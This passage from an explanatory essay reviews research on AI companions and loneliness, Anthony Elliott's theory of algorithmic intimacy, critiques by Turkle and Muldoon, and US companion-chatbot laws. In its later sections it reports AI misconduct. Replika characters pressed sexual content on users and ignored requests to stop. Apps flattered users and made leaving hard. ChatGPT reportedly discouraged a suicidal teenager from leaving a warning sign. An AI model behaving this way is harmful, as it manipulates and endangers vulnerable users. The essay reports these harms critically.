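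They then ran a week-long version, in which 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before each chat to 30.7 after it. On four of the seven days, the people who had just chatted were clearly less lonely than the comparison group.

However, loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among those with the chatbot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that users can get temporary relief every day, but not that the relief builds up. How people feel right after a conversation is not enough to judge the chatbot's longer-term effect.

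### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a longer trial with 981 adults. They asked each person to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups. In a typical personal conversation, the participant asked ChatGPT for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for.

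The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and contact with other people on a scale from 0 to 5. They also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being separated from it, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. They had registered their main questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

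People who had personal conversations with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones (by 0.03 in the researchers' model) but slightly less dependent on it (by 0.06). The voice versions initially looked better than text on both measures, but the advantage shrank among people who used them a lot. Because participants were randomly assigned, these differences are evidence of cause and effect, but they are tiny.

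The result that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Elliott would expect that. But the participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and their averages ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, without either causing the other. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that does not rule out this possibility.

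The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all nine conditions, loneliness and contact with people fell slightly over the month, and the researchers say holidays or the season could explain both declines. Most participants had never used a companion app, and the average participant talked to the chatbot for just over five minutes a day, so we can learn little from the trial about someone like Derek.

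His kind of attachment may not be typical even among people who use AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to a daily chat with a companion or to word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

### Self-disclosure on Character.AI

The main evidence on people who had already chosen a companion comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages.

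Only 11.8 per cent said companionship was their main reason for using their chatbot, but 51 per cent described it with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support from others and belonging. Seven more questions measured self-disclosure, or people's willingness to share private thoughts with the chatbot.

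Users who came to the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. Among them, each standard deviation of extra disclosure (roughly the difference between an average user and a fairly open one) was associated with well-being 0.30 lower. Among people who used the chatbots mainly for something else, the same difference was associated with well-being 0.08 higher.

Stanford University (2026) reported that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. This is awkward for companies that offer AI companions, because confiding in someone normally brings people closer and does them good. The result fits Elliott's suspicion that a bond with a machine lacks something a human bond provides.

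The survey cannot show that because it asked everyone only once, and Zhang and colleagues say that it does not establish cause. In the donated chats, conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress, and 18 per cent of them involved suicidal thoughts. People who tell a chatbot such things were very likely unhappy before they opened the app. Also, half of the well-being questions are about connection with other people, so anyone who came to Character.AI because they had no friends would start with a low score.

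The disclosure result is also fragile, because it depends on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason. When the researchers instead counted everyone who described a chatbot in companionable terms, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The evidence on isolated users is firmer. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and they had lower well-being whether or not they did so. The gap in well-being between people with small and large social circles was no narrower among those who used chatbots for companionship, as it should have been if chatbots made up for missing friends.

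For *Living with AI Companions*, the same group surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year, and 439 of the original 1,182 responded. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, which largely accounted for their lower well-being. This is consistent with companions displacing human company, but the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so the loss of company may have come first. Involvement a year earlier did not directly predict later well-being.

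### What happened when people stopped

In a study with a stronger design, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there among the 442 who answered another survey two weeks later.

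The effect is small, and mood did not measurably change. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have led some to make an effort to see people. Still, this is the clearest evidence so far that using AI can displace human company, and most of the participants were not looking for company from it. About 84 per cent used ChatGPT chiefly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used AI socially.

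Some wrote afterwards that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. If a man asks ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap, he gets a good answer and doesn't ring his father. Losing such calls is compatible with the comfort De Freitas and colleagues measured, since a conversation with a chatbot can cheer someone up this evening while the habit of asking a machine gradually leads him to talk less with other people.

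The result supports Elliott's general worry about handing everyday life to machines. It fits less well with his explanation that people want to escape the emotional demands of others, since the man with the dripping tap only wanted to fix it and wasn't avoiding his father.

It is unclear how far this applies to devoted users of companions, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That requirement probably kept out anyone in love with it.

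## Who or what weakens human agency

Elliott's central argument is about people who ask machines what to do about their friends, their partners and themselves. Doing so can weaken their agency, meaning their capacity to make and act on their own decisions, whereas asking a chatbot how to fix a tap barely affects it.

### How delegation becomes a way of life

Elliott argues that people hand personal decisions to software in the hope of a safer result, because other people are unpredictable and sometimes cruel. Hughes's *Love in the time of AI* (2026) describes Lamar, a young British man who turned to a chatbot after his girlfriend cheated on him with his best friend. He wanted to confide in something more predictable, and he now regards the chatbot, Julia, as his girlfriend.

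In the second step, a single decision becomes what Elliott calls a life strategy, a settled way of conducting one's life. Lamar plans to adopt children and have Julia help raise them as their mother. He would tell them that humans can't really be trusted, a conclusion he has drawn from one betrayal.

Elliott argues that people who live like this lose touch with their own feelings. Suppose a woman gets a message from an old friend who once let her down. If she thinks about it for an evening, she may discover that she is still angry, or that she misses him. If she pastes it into a chatbot and sends the reply it drafts, she answers him without finding out how she feels. After years of this, she might have a smooth friendship but little idea of what she wants from it.

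Elliott concludes that the danger to intimate relationships is "the orientation of various life-strategies lived in accordance with automated machine intelligence" (p. viii, quoted in Brzeziński), not the digital revolution as such. A woman could ask a chatbot for a draft, dislike it, and so realise what she wanted to write.

Lamar's story fits the first two steps well, but the third is harder to establish. He seems to know what he feels, which is that he was badly hurt and does not want it to happen again. Elliott could answer that a man with such a ready explanation has stopped examining his feelings. But then both confusion and confidence about one's feelings would support the theory, and it is hard to see what would count against it. The last step assumes that the way of living can be separated from the product, which is difficult if a company designs the product to encourage that way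 of living.

### Outsourcing

In a 2024 discussion of *Algorithms of Anxiety* with the Blog of the APA, Elliott described this delegation as "outsourcing". In his account, people look for apps to take over their capacity to make decisions, and they hand over with it a freedom that earlier generations fought for. They then no longer have to think about the decision, apart from an occasional click to consent.

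Elliott worries about people who let algorithms make their decisions. The business metaphor of outsourcing only partly fits them, because a firm that outsources its payroll still decides whom to employ and what to pay them, and it can take the work back. These people are more like a firm that closed its workshop and, ten years later, employs nobody who can judge the supplier's work.

Elliott also applies the word broadly, to therapy bots, shopping assistants and even autonomous weapons. A man who lets Netflix choose his film loses a little practice at choosing films, which hardly matters. Letting an app choose whom he meets could matter much more, because he may need practice at making that choice himself to learn what he wants from a partner.

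In the same interview, Elliott suggests that *Algorithms of Anxiety* might be seen as an update of Jacques Ellul, the French philosopher who wrote *The Technological Society*. Ellul argued that techniques come before goals, and that people do things largely because they have become possible. This fits poorly with Elliott's 2022 thesis, because if the mere existence of a matching app leads people to use it, the technology is part of the cause. Elliott now also calls predictions "substitutes for individual agency", which gives machines a larger role than the earlier book did.

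### Three forms of algorithmic intimacy

Elliott's last chapter tries to sort the ways people rely on machines into three forms. According to Yao, he draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's notion of general cognitive strategies (pp. 139–140), which concern how people see themselves and their relation to the world. Habermas argued in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968) that people seek knowledge to control things, to understand one another and to free themselves from hidden constraints. Elliott's three forms seem to derive from these aims.

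Leila, an invented user, is a 29-year-old surveyor who has moved to a new city and talks every evening to an AI companion she calls Sam.

In the conventional form of algorithmic intimacy, people concentrate on rules and procedures for organising their relationships. Leila has Sam remind her to ring her mother on Sundays. She also asks Sam how long to wait before answering a man she met at work, and waits the three hours Sam suggests.

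The cohesive form is about community, agreement and solidarity. Leila joins an online forum where people discuss their chatbot companions. When an update changes how the chatbots talk, the members comfort each other, and two who live nearby meet her for coffee.

In the individualised form, people use the machine for imagination, invention and self-exploration. Leila and Sam make up a story about a woman who gives up surveying to restore boats. Leila also practises telling her father that she has left his church, and finds she minds his disappointment more than his anger.

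All three forms could occur in one evening on one app. Akimaru reports that Elliott thinks most dealings between people and machines fit one of the forms or a combination of them. Because combinations are allowed, it is hard to imagine a case that fits none, so the scheme is a way of looking at cases rather than a theory that evidence could refute. It still draws attention to what people are trying to do with a machine, which a count of hours or messages leaves out.

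But the form does not determine whether the habit is good for Leila. The conventional reminder gets her to ring her mother, while the imaginative rehearsal might give her a reason never to speak to her father. A researcher could find out only by asking her some months later whether she had told him.

### The reviewers' objections

In a review, Akimaru argues that Elliott wants to defend people's agency but describes its loss. Akimaru compares the recommendations on matching apps with *omiai*, the Japanese custom of introductions to possible spouses, because both narrow the choice before a person makes it. Elliott would say that someone who polishes a profile to attract more matches is trying to take control. Other scholars, including the sociologist Eva Illouz, see such people as caught in a structure that determines what counts as attractive. Akimaru thinks Elliott's case for agency has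 weakened and doubts that he can rescue it without rethinking the old opposition between agency and social structure.

The case of Sophia, a 22-year-old Chinese student with an AI boyfriend, shows why this question is hard to settle. She says in the Otago Daily Times that real people "cannot be fully defined or controlled", whereas a chatbot need not diminish her sense of self. The newspaper's reviewer suggests that she may be rejecting traditional expectations of women or avoiding getting hurt, and she could well be doing both.

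Elliott's best reply is that people can use their agency in ways that reduce it. A man who starts gambling makes a free choice, but he may be much less free a year later. It is therefore consistent to say that people choose their life strategies and that some of these strategies weaken their ability to choose. Elliott also insists that people and "the existing institutions in which they live their lives" choose how to respond to the digital revolution (p. 162, quoted in Trauttmansdorff). His reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't explain how to recognise when a choice has become a dependence.

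Trauttmansdorff's complaint that the book neglects how companies build these systems, how the systems fail and how users differ also bears on agency. In early 2023, a few months after the book appeared, the company Luka briefly removed erotic role-play from Replika. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reports that some users were so distraught that moderators of Reddit forums felt they had to post suicide-prevention information. Luka's change to its product had ended these users' relationships as they knew them, whatever life strategy they had adopted.

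Elliott could answer that he set out to write a theory and left the engineering to others, and that he does distinguish between users, through the three forms and the published accounts of people like the Woebot blogger. But sorting people by their attitude to a machine does not show who is most at risk. Leila and a man with no friends could both use a companion in the individualised way, and losing it would probably be far worse for him.

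### Turkle and the pretence of care

Elliott's scepticism about Sherry Turkle's pessimism is part of a wider objection. In Akimaru's account, Elliott criticises public debate that attributes changes in intimacy to technology alone and ignores their social, political and economic setting. Emilio Mordini, who reviewed the book for the journal *Prometheus* in 2024 under the title *From algorithms to enigma*, admired this restraint. The bookseller Booktopia quotes him praising the book's "careful avoidance of moralism and hypocrisy".

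Turkle's later book, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), blames the machines' pretence of caring. "Using the first person is the original sin of chatbots," she says in Laine Perfas's interview *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026). She objects that the word "I" suggests someone who cares, when there is no one. A person may have a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT, but the program does not care what they do after they leave their desk.

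Turkle argues that people were ready for this long before chatbots could talk well. Robotic toys such as Tamagotchis and Furbies taught children to love things that seemed to need them, and social media then accustomed people to turning to a screen when they felt sad.

ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, complicates the charge of deceit. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how it worked, but she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The science writer James Gleick recounts this in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of Turkle's book and a history of ELIZA.

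The secretary held no false belief about the program, so nobody had deceived her in the ordinary sense. Muldoon and Parke describe her situation using the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that conflicts with a conscious belief. For example, someone on a glass floor high above a street can believe that it is safe and still feel afraid. If companions affect people in this way, Turkle is right that the pretence is powerful, but telling people the truth will not remove its power.

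Her explanation also leaves out people who don't want care from a machine. People who used AI assistants mostly for practical purposes saw more of other people when they gave the assistants up for two weeks, which can happen without a machine pretending to love its users.

Elliott and Turkle disagree less than Elliott's scepticism suggests. Turkle also blames cuts to therapy, social support and social work, and accuses the technology industry of worsening loneliness and then selling a cure. Elliott similarly complains that apps treat social problems as individual ones. But Turkle thinks a bond with a machine is a mistake from the start, whereas Elliott's individualised form of algorithmic intimacy allows that someone could learn from one.

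### Muldoon and the companies

The sociologist James Muldoon looks more closely at who profits. For *Love Machines* (2026) he interviewed users, developers and chatbots, and he writes about the social conditions behind AI companions and the unregulated corporations that sell them. Hughes finds him cautious and open-minded, willing to ask whether an AI therapist is better than nobody. The Otago Daily Times reviewer found "only fleeting critique" of the economics in the book. Muldoon critiques the economics more fully in his article with Jul Jeonghyun Parke.

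Muldoon and Parke describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". A man downloads a companion app to feel less lonely. If the app helps him make friends and he cancels his subscription, the company loses a customer, but if he becomes dependent on it, the company keeps earning money from him and collects more of his data. They call the result "cruel companionship", after the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", in which the thing a person hopes will make her happy makes it harder for her to be happy.

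They describe three ways a chatbot can weaken a user's agency. Its constant affirmation gives users a reason to return, and the attachment they form then makes it hard to leave. The relationship is also unequal, because only the user can get hurt and only the company can change the terms. Finally, people who find the chatbot easier than human company may stop practising the skills they need to be with other people.

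Some evidence concerns particular design and sales practices. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of app-store reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika characters bringing up sex uninvited and ignoring commands to stop. Other users received intimate-sounding voice messages that they had to pay to hear. It is hard to see these messages as part of the user's life strategy.

The incentive may be weaker than the paradox implies, at least for now. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, mostly through subscriptions. At that rate, someone like Derek, who talked to his companion for 12 hours a day, would bring in about $11 a month. But under a flat subscription he pays the same for one hour as for twelve, and the company pays for the computing power the extra hours use, so it gains from them only if they keep him subscribed.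 With advertising, every hour would earn money. The same firm estimated that advertising could raise hourly revenue fivefold, which would bring the revenue from Derek to about $54 a month.

Muldoon and Elliott mostly explain different things. The company incentives Muldoon describes help explain why so many apps flatter their users and make it hard to say goodbye. Elliott's account explains why Lamar wanted a partner who could never betray him, which company incentives do not. A companion app run by a charity, with no subscriptions or advertisements, would be a good test. If its users still withdrew from other people, Elliott's explanation would look stronger, and if they did not, Muldoon's would.

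Which cause comes first matters a good deal in practice. Hughes reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about people's relationships with ChatGPT, he said the company would give people "quite a bit of personal freedom". A company could similarly use Elliott's thesis to argue that any harm comes from how customers choose to live. Elliott would have grounds to object, because in a passage quoted by Bishop he describes the attitudes behind his three forms as interwoven with the "economic logics" of intelligent machines. But his description is too general to help a regulator much.

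### What the law asks of companies

Elliott's formula fits worst when the user is a child in danger, because better habits of self-reflection are not much of an answer when a chatbot fails to protect that child. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, according to his parents, and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. Hughes reports that the chatbot had discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. His parents sued OpenAI, which denied responsibility but announced new safeguards.

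New York and California now have laws on AI companions. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that the companion is not human | All users, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Anyone who might reasonably be misled, and all users known to be minors |
| Extra protection for minors | None in the notice rule, which covers all ages | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content |
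| Users who mention suicide or self-harm | The company must try to detect this and refer them to crisis services | The company must refer them to crisis services and publish its protocol |
| Enforcement | The state attorney general | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The New York notice rule is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The law firm Fenwick describes the self-harm duties in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, compares the two states' laws in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* and notes that only California lets individuals sue.

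The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. It therefore appears to cover general-purpose chatbots, which makes sense because people like Vera fall in love with them too. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data.

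California went further in September 2026 with laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Australia, where Elliott works, has banned social media for under-16s. Critics quoted by Hughes expect the ban to push teenagers towards darker parts of the internet.

Elliott's own proposal is broader and much vaguer. He told the Blog of the APA that governments, technology companies and users should work together to create "emotional literacy" in how society deals with automated machines. He did not say what this would involve, but judging by his argument, people would probably learn to notice what they feel before they ask a machine what to do. Leila, for example, might decide whether she likes the man from work before she asks Sam when to answer him.

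A user learns from the notices only that she is talking to software, which Weizenbaum's secretary already knew. The duties to refer people to crisis services are more useful because they apply whether or not the user understands her situation. But California's 2025 act does not stop a company from designing a companion that flatters adults or makes them feel guilty for leaving. Derek could still talk to his companion for 12 hours a day, and the company would not have to remind him that it was a program if the app already made that obvious.
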